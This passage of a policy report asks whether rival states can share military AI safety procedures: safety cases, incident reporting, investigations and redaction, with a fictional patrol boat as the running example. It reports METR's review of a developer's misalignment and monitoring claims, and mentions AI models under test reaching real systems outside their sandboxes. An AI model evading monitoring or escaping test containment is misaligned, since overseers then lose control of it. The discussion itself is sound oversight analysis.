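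The reports describe how particular weapons performed, so a state that shared only procedures would withhold them too. But without the reports, outsiders find it harder to tell whether the office does the job its charter describes. For example, a rival that read only the 2023 directive would learn about the director's duties but not about the 96 missing civilian posts.

### JSP 936 in the United Kingdom

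The British rules, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), are broader. They apply to AI in surveillance, command systems, decision support and human resources, so they would cover the unarmed patrol boat. "Risk owners", the people responsible for a given risk, must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. UK Defence Journal reported that by 2025 each major defence organization had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

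Some of the requirements would work in any military and reveal nothing about a British system. When a team buys a civilian robot that uses AI, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the maker had in mind, then test how much performance drops. For riskier AI components, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and have that reasoning approved.

The ministry also admits that its teams cannot yet comply with everything. Its cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it but must assess and manage the additional risk. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

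JSP 936 also shows how a government separates the shareable part of a procedure from the rest. In the public version, the ministry replaced references to certain internal policies with a placeholder, which it says makes no material difference to the content. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, describes the second part of JSP 936 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risks that the public cannot obtain. An outsider can therefore read who must assess a risk without seeing the toolkit.

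British teams have trouble applying JSP 936 even when they have access to internal guidance. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarizes a report that identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. The report concluded that the policy provides a foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and stronger organizational capabilities. A rival working only from the public part of the policy would start at a greater disadvantage.

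### Test practices from an unofficial dialogue

Experts from rival states have already written test procedures together. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes a white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, who worked on it for nearly two years in a Track II dialogue. They agreed on 22 practices for weapons and related systems in which AI plays a significant part.

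Several practices concern timing and responsibility. Designers should include test requirements from the beginning, testing should continue after deployment, and a military should repeat its hazard analysis before using a system in a new setting. Other practices involve testing for known problems, such as rare situations, enemy deception and the weaknesses of large language models. The summary gives no pass marks and describes no particular system.

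The experts want states to publish "aspects of their processes and approaches" to testing military AI. They also want governments to discuss lessons from development and deployment with each other, including test standards and the role of testing in preventing incidents. They are more cautious about results. Test plans should specify how results will reach "all relevant stakeholders", but none of the experts' practices calls for governments to publish them. Each government can also decide which aspects of its processes to release. The United States could point to Directive 3000.09, which it had already published.

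The list supports the first premise, since experts from rival countries wrote down test procedures without revealing facts about a weapon. It is weaker evidence that their militaries would test alike. One practice calls for test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, but two militaries could both accept that wording while one tested in a storm and the other in a calm harbour. The participants left governments to consider which practices might later form part of a political or legal agreement.

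### The safety case and its reviewer

A reviewer may face hundreds of log entries and test reports, and needs to know what they show together about a system's safety. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides its main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) traces the British offshore industry's formal adoption of safety cases to the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

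The main claim for the unarmed patrol boat might be that it is acceptably safe for autonomous patrols in the trial area, in waves up to 3 metres. Three smaller claims could support it:

- *The monitor stops the boat before a collision.* The evidence is the code review and the 300 staged approaches.
- *Operators reject approaches to fishing boats.* The evidence is a set of exercises with crews who did not know which targets were civilian.
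- *The boat stays within its approved limits.* The evidence is a test of the software that sends it home when the waves get too high.

An independent reviewer looks for ways this argument could be wrong. She might ask for the raw radar recordings and discover that every target in the staged approaches had a steel hull. Since waves can hide a small wooden boat from the radar, the evidence would not support the claim about collisions. She could then refuse to endorse the case, call for new trials or restrict patrols to calm water. She would also look for hazards that the argument omits, such as a warship's captain mistaking the patrol boat's approach for an attack.

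A state can share the structure of a safety case without its contents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a library of templates, including patterns for systems that change after deployment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also provides templates and relates their structure to the three-part safety case common in UK defence. A receiving state could take a template and fill in claims about its own boat.

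A template does not define when a reviewer should accept the case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about certifying autonomous machinery, notes that auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. A procedure can specify how they assess it without specifying what would make it acceptable. NASA's approach partly solves this by setting the acceptable risk in advance, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence shows that the system meets it. For the most advanced AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that no well-established method exists yet, and lists how to involve outside reviewers among the unsolved institutional problems.

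### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can go through every formal step and still miss a fatal danger. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009 after an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded that escaping fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank.

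The aircraft had a recent safety case, produced between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence project team managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser. The analysts had logged a fire hazard in the compartment but rated it improbable. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

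Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. The project team gave the job too little experienced supervision. QinetiQ's representative supported the result without reading the manufacturer's reports. Haddon-Cave also criticized years of cuts and reorganizations that had distracted the ministry from airworthiness.

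British engineers could have seen the risk of fuel meeting a hot duct using existing techniques. They also had a log, a safety case and an independent adviser, so the accident shows that procedures can fail even when the matching techniques are available. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, with more involvement from the people who operate the aircraft. His recommendations led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority.

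### Reviews of redacted evidence

Nimrod's adviser did not read the reports that were available, and a rival given only the procedures would have no reports to read. Reviews of a civilian AI company give some idea of how much the missing material can matter.

In August 2026 the US developer Anthropic issued *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its own AI models, and published a redacted version. Like a safety case, the report contains numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the argument about misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they read the internal version.

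The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low. They attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to safeguards. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who followed the same argument claim by claim could have trusted the monitoring too much. The review was fairly light and relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

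METR had more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, much as a state would want to keep its weapon tests secret from a rival. METR could still publish its main conclusions without that evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

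Redaction may remove more of the evidence against a system's safety than the evidence for it. Examples of safeguards failing are useful to reviewers, but developers and militaries have good reason to hide them. The published part of a safety case may therefore look more convincing than the whole. One company's reports cannot show how often this happens, and weapons differ from commercial models, but militaries usually have stronger reasons for secrecy than companies do.

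METR's terms suggest a partial remedy that states could share. The reviewers had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended significantly on the redacted material. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. A military review board could follow the same rule when it reports to a legislature or an ally, so its readers would at least know where the gaps were.

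A rival that receives only the procedure sees neither the claims made about a system nor the evidence for them. It may learn that the sharing state has a review board, but not whether the board has ever caught a serious fault, so it could copy an arrangement that works badly. It can still review its own weapons without the sharing state's test results, because its reviewers can examine its own evidence if its military gives them access.

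### What a receiving state must provide for itself

A state can share a charter for a review board, a list of the decisions that need the board's consent, the triggers for a retest and the rule that every test attempt be recorded. These documents can specify what reviewers may see, what qualifications they need and whether they may withhold consent, but the receiving state has to put those provisions into practice.

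Reviewers need more than a legal right to information. DOT&E kept its formal duties when the stopped contract disrupted its test data, but its staff had less to examine for those two months. Contractors can create similar gaps. The workshop report on autonomous machinery discusses suppliers hiding the inner part of a safety case to protect their intellectual property, and it treats the conflict between that protection and safety as fundamental. If the company that supplied the patrol boat's classifier refused to describe its training images, the navy's reviewers might never learn that few of those images showed fishing boats in rough water.

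Reviewers also need enough competence to notice what is missing. According to the same workshop report, auditing the safety case for an AI function requires a high level of expertise in safety assurance and data science. Directive 3000.09 makes an under secretary responsible for certifying and training testers. A sharing state could offer a general course in statistics and test design, but some of the best teaching examples would be its own weapons' failures, which it would want to keep secret. The receiving state could collect examples from its own accidents if it investigated them honestly.

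Reviewers' freedom to refuse approval is the hardest part of independent review to transfer. Even if a charter gives reviewers a veto, an officer who expects to lose a promotion for using it may sign anyway. In the United States, the test office can report to Congress, outside the military, and senior rank once helped its staff argue with programme leaders. A state without an independent legislature could have its reviewers report to an inspectorate outside the command that will receive the weapon. In civil aviation, foreign auditors examine a country's safety oversight, but few militaries would accept this for their weapons. Under any of these arrangements, the receiving state's leaders would have to accept refusals they disliked.

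## Incident reporting and investigation

The patrol boat's hazard log requires a review after any unplanned approach to another vessel. The review will happen only if someone reports the approach, and the person who knows most about it may be the operator who approved it by mistake. Reporting rules are meant to get information from people who have reasons to keep quiet. Investigation rules set out who determines the causes and who is told the findings. Both apply to accidents and to incidents, which are events that endangered safety but may have harmed nobody.

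### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known model is civil aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

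The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, founded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with NASA in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can all report errors, even ones that seem trivial and caused no harm. For example, a pilot who climbs past an assigned altitude and then corrects the error can report it.

The report goes to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence. The FAA uses this arrangement because it recognized that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to its explanation quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US pilots' association AOPA.

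Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to discipline the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a radar record, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension under certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, with no crime, accident or lack of competence involved. The pilot must have had no other violation in the past five years and must show that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days. This limited immunity gives people a selfish reason to report without protecting recklessness.

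NASA staff may then call the reporter for details before removing the reporter's identity. They send back the part of the form that carries the name, which also serves as proof of reporting, and keep no copy. They delete the names of people and companies and make dates and times less precise. In 2012 the programme's director, Linda Connell, said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years and a million reports (Wood, 2012, *ASRS marks 1 million reports*).

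NASA shares lessons with the people who fly and maintain aircraft in a public database, a newsletter and alert notices. It sends each notice to whoever can fix the hazard, such as the airport if a taxiway sign is confusing. NASA does not order anyone to act, so the fix depends on the airport, the manufacturer or the FAA.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, and NASA ASRS's *CALLBACK* newsletter puts the total at more than 2.3 million. Reports can show that a hazard exists, but the number of reports does not measure how common it is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA ASRS (2021) attributes to the drop in flights during the pandemic. The FAA warns that many people never report, that some report mainly to protect themselves,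 and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence.

Alerts have not kept pace with reports. By mid-2016 the programme had issued more than 6,200 alerts from about 1.37 million reports, or roughly one for every 220 (NASA ASRS, 2016). In 2023 officials expected about 243 alerts, or one for every 440 reports (General Aviation News, *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023*, 2023). Many new reports may describe hazards that NASA already knows about, but a shortage of analysts could also explain some of the decline. While Connell was director, she told InvestigateWest, a US news organization, that funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but the programme fully processed only 20 percent. A receiving state that copied the reporting form without hiring the experts would collect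 many reports that nobody read.

### Counterparts in China and Russia

None of these rules describes an aircraft, and other countries have copied them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires its member states to have a voluntary reporting system. ICAO's *Voluntary and Confidential Reporting* recommends that a body other than the regulator run it, because people could be deterred from reporting if they even think the regulator might punish them.

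China's version, the Sino Confidential Aviation Safety System (SCASS), dates from 2004. ICAO's *States voluntary safety reporting system* gives a contact address for it at the Civil Aviation University of China, so reports nominally go to a recipient outside the regulator. Contact with the American programme continued after the launch, and Connell (2016) presented the NASA model at an aviation safety seminar in Tianjin, the university's home city. SCASS also belongs to an international group of confidential reporting systems, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group*. Full members must offer voluntary reporting and protect confidentiality. Emerging systems can attend as observers, though members may ask them to leave sensitive discussions.

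Chinese airlines say they receive large numbers of reports through their own schemes. Xiamen Airlines received 21,365 voluntary reports in 2024 and made 7,879 corrections, according to *Safety Leadership in Practice*, published by the airlines' trade association, IATA. Another Chinese carrier claims nearly 60,000 reports since June 2020 in a company filing, *Comprehensively promote the voluntary reporting platform under the brand of “I-CARE”*. Both totals count reports that employees made to their employer rather than to a separate body such as NASA, and neither shows how many reports SCASS receives. They suggest that Chinese aviation workers will report many hazards under some conditions, but airlines may also be rewarding volume, in which case many of the reports could be trivial.

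The regulator has acknowledged some reluctance to report. In May 2022, two months after the crash of China Eastern flight 5735, it urged frontline staff to be willing, and to "dare", to act as safety whistleblowers, according to *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* (Thomas, 2022), which drew on a Reuters story. The appeal suggests that reporting did not feel safe, but it does not show how often anyone suffers for reporting, or whether SCASS users feel safer than people who report to their airline.

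Russia's system dates from 1992 and came out of direct cooperation with NASA. Its founders belonged to a private safety association that Soviet aviation experts had set up on an American model. Shelkovnikov and Tarasevich (2009), in *Flight Safety Foundation–International Is 20*, describe how the association spent its first income on more than 1,000 copies of ICAO's accident prevention manual. Only about 50 copies had reached the country before, and senior officials kept those on their shelves while the people who ran flights had none. A safety procedure shared with a rival's defence ministry could likewise stay with senior officials and not reach the people who need it.

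Soviet secrecy had also kept safety data from circulating. Flight Safety Foundation's *Accident and Incident Investigation In Soviet Practice* (1992) credits the political opening under Mikhail Gorbachev with loosening those restrictions. But a formal system does not guarantee candour. The Moscow Times (2023) relayed an account that a former pilot at Nordwind, a Russian airline, gave to the investigative outlet Proekt. The pilot said that fuel leaked from a Boeing 737 as its engines started, which did not surprise the technicians because it had happened several times before. The earlier leaks were missing from the log because managers had asked staff not to write anything down. This is one pilot's story about one airline, at a time when Western sanctions were making repairs harder, but it shows how easily an employer can defeat a reporting rule. A confidential channel to an outside body would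 have helped only if the technicians had trusted it.

### Annex 13 investigations

When an aircraft crashes, investigators hold a formal inquiry under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, instead of relying on voluntary reports. The country where the crash happened normally leads the inquiry. Countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives, so American investigators often take part when a Boeing crashes abroad. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

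The lead country must publish a final report as soon as possible, within twelve months where practicable, and issue interim statements if it takes longer. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites industry data showing that only 57 percent of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a published final report. It attributes delays most often to criminal proceedings, but also to national security, scarce expertise and governments investigating their own agencies. Military accidents would raise most of these problems at once.

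In March 2026 ICAO's council changed the annex in response to investigations that had stalled or never produced a report. ICAO says investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. If a country has a conflict of interest, it can hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or invite outside observers. The changes apply from November 23, 2028, and carry no penalties for a country that stays silent.

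### China Eastern flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 fell from 29,000 feet into a mountainside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China opened an investigation and issued a preliminary report. It also sent the damaged flight recorders to the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, whose laboratory extracted the data. Despite their tense rivalry, the two countries followed the agreed procedure and even exchanged technical evidence.

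The CAAC did not publish the findings. On the second anniversary, in 2024, it said it had found no problems with the aircraft, crew or weather, but did not explain the dive. It later refused a public request for information on national security grounds, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*.

The NTSB in Washington eventually released the recorder data. A Chinese citizen had requested its records in January 2026 under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the agency replied on April 29, according to *China Eastern MU5735* on the aviation blog Fliegerfaust. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial copy of the agency's email, quotes the law behind the release, which requires the NTSB to disclose its records on a foreign investigation once the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever comes first.

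The data show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position while the aircraft was cruising. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. In *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, Regan quotes an aviation expert who considers the sequence much more consistent with a deliberate shutoff than with mechanical failure. He also cautions that the data cannot prove who moved the switches or why. The NTSB recovered four cockpit voice recordings, sent them to China and kept no copies. The CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional. When the American records appeared, China had published no final report and no update since the 2024 statement.

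A receiving state can evidently carry out most of a shared procedure and stop before the step that would embarrass it. How much this matters depends on what the sharing state wants. If it wants fewer accidents in the rival's forces, a secret report that reaches the right units could be enough. The CAAC may likewise have acted on findings it has not published. But other countries' airlines learn nothing from a secret report, and outsiders cannot tell whether anything was corrected, so a sharing state that wanted reassurance would get very little.

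### Safety inquiries in the armed forces

Military investigators face an extra difficulty because their witnesses are subject to orders and military law. The US Air Force deals with this by running two inquiries after a serious aircraft accident. A safety board looks for the causes to prevent a repeat. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use testimony given under that promise to punish anyone. A separate accident board collects evidence for lawsuits and possible disciplinary action, and its report is usually public. The safety board gives the accident board physical evidence, such as wreckage and flight data, but not the confidential testimony.

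A state could explain the division between the two boards in a page, without mentioning any weapon. It would not have to reveal its most candid analysis, which stays inside the service. But the receiving state's pilots have to believe that what they tell one board will not reach the other, and they will judge that by what happens to the first few pilots who talk.

Evidence from the Russian armed forces suggests how hard it can be to establish confidential incident reporting. Novoselskiy, a lieutenant colonel who taught at a Russian air force academy, argued in *Система конфиденциальных сообщений для предотвращения авиационных происшествий* (2014) that military aviation should make more use of confidential reporting to prevent accidents. Novoselskiy thought the main obstacle was the mentality of commanders and subordinates. Units had no rules for handling the reports, commanders doubted their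 value, and personnel had grown used to defects and no longer saw them as dangerous.

Novoselskiy also noted that Russian commanders have a reason to resist, because they carry full personal responsibility for flight safety and cannot delegate it. He wanted commanders to answer for an airman's error if they had not acted on subordinates' repeated reports of the underlying problem. That would give commanders a reason to fix hazards, but also to stop subordinates from writing reports. Sending reports to a body outside the chain of command would make them harder to suppress, although that body's staff would need security clearances.

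Pilots who report to NASA are also hard to identify because it receives more than 10,000 reports a month. If a navy has six uncrewed patrol boats with a few operators each, removing the operator's name from a report about a near collision in a storm does very little to hide who it was, since everyone knows who was on duty. A military could make operators harder to identify by pooling reports from all its uncrewed systems, but it would have to remove more detail from each report, including some that would be useful to engineers.

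### What an AI incident report must contain

Suppose that the patrol boat's classifier labels a trawler as a naval craft, the operator approves the approach out of habit, and the radar monitor stops the boat at 200 metres. Nobody is hurt. These are the facts that investigators would need, with invented details:

| What to record | Patrol boat example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The event and its possible outcome | Boat approached a trawler and stopped; a collision could have killed the crew | Judging severity when no harm occurred |
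| Intended behaviour | Boat should have stayed on its patrol route | Separating a malfunction from a bad order |
| Exact software version | Classifier retrained nine days earlier | Checking whether the latest change caused the error |
| Inputs | Camera and radar data from the previous five minutes | Replaying the event |
| Conditions | Waves of 2.5 metres, poor light | Checking whether the boat was within its approved limits |
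| Permissions and connections | Boat could steer itself and send data to shore | Finding how far an error could spread |
| Controls that worked or failed | Operator approved in two seconds; monitor stopped the boat | Deciding which controls to strengthen |
| Response | Navy suspended rough-water patrols | Confirming that someone acted |

Investigators can examine a broken pump weeks after it fails, but the software version and inputs behind an error can be lost sooner. A retrained classifier may no longer make the same mistake, and a camera may overwrite its pictures within hours. If nobody saved the version and inputs, the team may never find out why the error occurred. A rule can require the boat to save its data automatically whenever the monitor intervenes, which would also produce a report even if the operator was afraid to file one. The recording would show that she approved the approach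 in two seconds, but perhaps only she could explain that she had stopped looking at the pictures because there were too many requests.

An organization can learn from another's AI incident without knowing anything about the model involved. In 2026, AI models under test at several companies reached real computer systems outside the test. The lesson is to confirm that a test environment is isolated before starting the test. A procedure could require someone outside the test team to try to reach an outside address from within the environment, record that the attempt failed, and repeat the check after every change to the network. This requires only ordinary network engineering.

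The same check would suit a military testing an AI system for planning missile defence. If the simulation shared a connection with the real command network, a practice order could reach a live battery. Adopting the check would make a rival less likely to fire by accident without improving its missiles.

Suppose engineers discover that the patrol boat's classifier mislabels wooden trawlers when the sun is low, and that most of the errors disappear if the boat ignores any label with a confidence score below 0.93. This helps the navy that owns the boat, but it may not help a rival. The rival's classifier, trained on other pictures, may make its mistakes in fog and assign a score of 0.99 to some of them, so copying the threshold could leave its boats no safer. To judge whether the lesson applied, the rival would need to know about the first navy's model and training data, which that navy wants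 to hide. Without those details, the lesson is only a warning that classifiers can fail in unusual light, which the rival could find in public guidance.

A state could decide which incident lessons to share by considering where each correction was made. Changes to a network connection, an approval step or a stop distance often make sense in another organization. Corrections inside the model reveal more and usually don't make sense elsewhere.

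### The incident-alert pledge in the Paris Call

Governments have begun to discuss telling each other about AI incidents. The subject came up at the 2026 G7 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and companies on the most advanced AI models.

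Macron announced that the participants had committed to sharing alerts better after serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is more cautious. Its signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" in general, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration does not specify who should receive the alerts, how soon they should be sent or what they should contain.

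It is firmer about protecting employees who raise concerns. Governments promise them secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. This resembles the protection the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives pilots, but it covers whistleblowers who report on reasonable grounds and offers no immunity to engineers who report their own mistakes.

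The list of supporters grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. Russia is not on either government's list. The declaration does not mention military systems, so even a signatory would have no clear duty to report that one of its armed drones had malfunctioned. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is more relevant for Washington and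 Beijing.

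## Removing the technical content from a procedure

Before sending a safety record through a channel like the one Trump and Xi agreed on, an official would have to decide what to delete. One example is the patrol boat's hazard log entry, in which the classifier labels a fishing boat as a naval craft. An editor could strip it in five stages, from the whole record down to an empty form. The patrol boat is fictional, and so are the wording and figures in this table.

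| Stage | What the receiving state gets |
|---|---|
| Full entry | The complete record, including the 12 percent error rate in rough water, the 200-metre stop distance and the 3-metre wave limit |
| Entry without system details | "An image classifier on an uncrewed vessel mislabels civilian craft in (condition removed). An operator approves each approach, and a separate monitor in conventional code stops the vessel at (distance removed). Residual rating: Catastrophic, Remote." |
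| Anonymous lesson | "Bad weather can make a classifier mislabel ships. Fit a simple monitor that does not depend on the classifier, and test it in bad weather against small wooden boats." |
| Totals | "Uncrewed vessels: 140 hazards recorded, 96 closed, 44 open." |
| Blank form with instructions | "Describe the hazard. List the conditions in which you tested each control. Name the official who accepts the remaining risk and the changes that would end the acceptance." |

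### What each stage gives away

A rival that reads the full entry learns how to defeat the boat. It can send its own ships past in rough water, when the classifier is least reliable. It can also keep the boat stopped by holding a dinghy within 200 metres of it, because the monitor stops the boat for any vessel that close. The rival also learns that the coast is likely to be unwatched when waves exceed 3 metres, because nobody has approved patrols in those conditions.

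The full entry is also the most useful version for the rival's own safety work, because it gives the rival's engineers a cause, a set of controls and a trial they could repeat. The error rates, however, apply only to one classifier. Deleting them therefore removes some of the most dangerous numbers but very little that would help a reader who wants the entry only for safety work.

Deleting words is harder, because "rough water" is both the weakness and the lesson. If the editor leaves it in, the rival learns when to approach. Without it, the rival's engineers learn only that a classifier fails in some condition, which they could have guessed. The edited version still shows that an operator and a separate monitor back each other up, but the idea of such a monitor is already public.

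A rival can still work out some of the deleted details. If a navy has only one type of uncrewed patrol boat, it cannot hide which boat the entry describes. The rival can find the stop distance by steering a trawler towards the boat and watching, and can estimate the weather limits by noting over a winter which conditions keep the boats in port. The classifier's error rates are much harder for outsiders to measure, so the editor should guard those most closely. The risk rating also shows that the navy accepted a Serious risk of killing a fishing crew, which a hostile government could publicize.

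For the anonymous lesson, the editor drops the log format and writes only what another team should do. The lesson can mention wooden boats because the problem comes from how wood reflects radar and might affect any navy's monitor. This is probably the best trade-off of the five, since it keeps a correction that works outside the model and drops nearly everything about the boat. But the lesson is barely anonymous when one government hands it directly to another. The sharing state could better hide the lesson's origin by publishing it in an annual collection with lessons from allies and civilian shipping.

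A rival might also suspect that the lesson is false and meant to steer its engineers towards a poor design, and the sender has removed the evidence that would show whether it is true. In this case the rival can test the lesson itself by staging approaches in bad weather. It would have less reason to trust a lesson that took years of trials to confirm.

From totals, such as the number of open hazards, the rival learns more about the sharing state than about safety. If that number falls every quarter, the rival can infer that the boats may soon be ready for service, but its engineers still don't know what any of the hazards are.

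Real totals are just as hard to interpret. *A brief review of ground and flight failures of Chinese spacecraft*, by Ji, Li and colleagues, reports 2,593 failures in orbit and 1,298 on the ground for 120 spacecraft launched between 2000 and 2017. That is about 22 failures in orbit per spacecraft, but the totals don't show whether these were minor faults or lost missions. There were about twice as many failures in orbit as on the ground, which could mean that ground tests miss a great deal or that engineers kept better records of flights.

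Totals are more useful for checking whether anyone is working through the log. A count alone would have shown that many hazards were still open in the Nimrod's supposedly finished safety case. A sharing state that wanted reassurance might therefore ask for the rival's totals, although it could not easily confirm them.

A rival state can learn more from the blank form than from the totals, and the form reveals nothing about the boat. How much the rival learns depends on the form's questions. A team could fill in a field labelled "Evidence" with 300 approaches to steel-hulled targets and feel satisfied. If the field instead read, "Which of the vessels you will meet are hardest for your sensor to detect, and did you test against them?", the team would think of wooden hulls without learning that another navy once forgot them. Intelligence officers could try to work backwards from each question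 to the mistake that inspired it, but they would learn little from a long list covering many kinds of sensor.

### Four risks of cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed shared procedures of this kind in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They compared four areas: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. "Protocols" here means written procedures and best practices. The paper is a structured set of expert judgements, with no experiment behind it, and it rates protocols as one of the two less challenging areas. It considers four risks:

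- *Cooperation could advance AI capabilities worldwide.* Protocols on established topics mostly standardize what people already know, so they should not push research forward.
- *It could help a rival catch up.* The risk is minimal if all parties already understand the subject.
- *It could expose sensitive information.* Nobody needs to disclose secrets in order to write down mutual knowledge.
- *It could give a rival the chance to do harm.* Drafting a protocol gives nobody access to an AI system, so there is nowhere to plant a backdoor.

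They qualify the last point because states and companies often use standards bodies to favour themselves. Their example is telecommunications standards that Chinese actors promoted internationally and then enforced on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

They also make an exception for detailed best practices on national security, which could expose sensitive information, and would cooperate on less sensitive topics instead. The full patrol boat entry clearly falls under this exception, and the entry without system details probably does too. The blank form is general enough to fall outside it.

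The low ratings for the second and third risks depend on both sides already having the knowledge. That assumption fits two governments drafting a common definition of an AI incident, but it fits this proposal less well, because the sharing state hopes to pass on something its rival lacks. Sharing a procedure the rival already knows is safe but achieves little, while sharing one it doesn't know increases both the benefit and the risk.

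Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing protocols in terms of outcomes instead of actions. For the patrol boat, an outcome rule might be "show that the vessel will not hit a craft that the classifier has mislabelled". This reveals less than a description of the radar monitor, but the rival would have to invent the monitor itself. They also want protocols to become more detailed, which, for military systems, conflicts with their own exception.

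### Whether procedures carry military capability

Sharing procedures would be easier to defend if they had no military value. Software development offers a way to check, because the US military sponsored a model made up of procedures. According to IEEE's *Capability maturity model*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in the mid-1980s with Department of Defense sponsorship. It places organizations on five levels. At level 1 they improvise, by level 3 they have written standards and mandatory training, and at level 5 they use measurements to keep improving their work. An organization can follow the model without receiving anyone else's code.

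The US Army's Fire Support Software Engineering Center at Fort Sill reached level 5 of the model's successor, CMMI. Route Fifty's *Fire support center gains CMMI Level 5* (2003) reported that the centre had cut coding defects by 80 percent over eight years and raised productivity by 48 percent, while its staff stayed at about 400. Fire support includes artillery, so this was a gain in fighting power. However, there was no comparison group, and better programming tools may account for some of the improvement.

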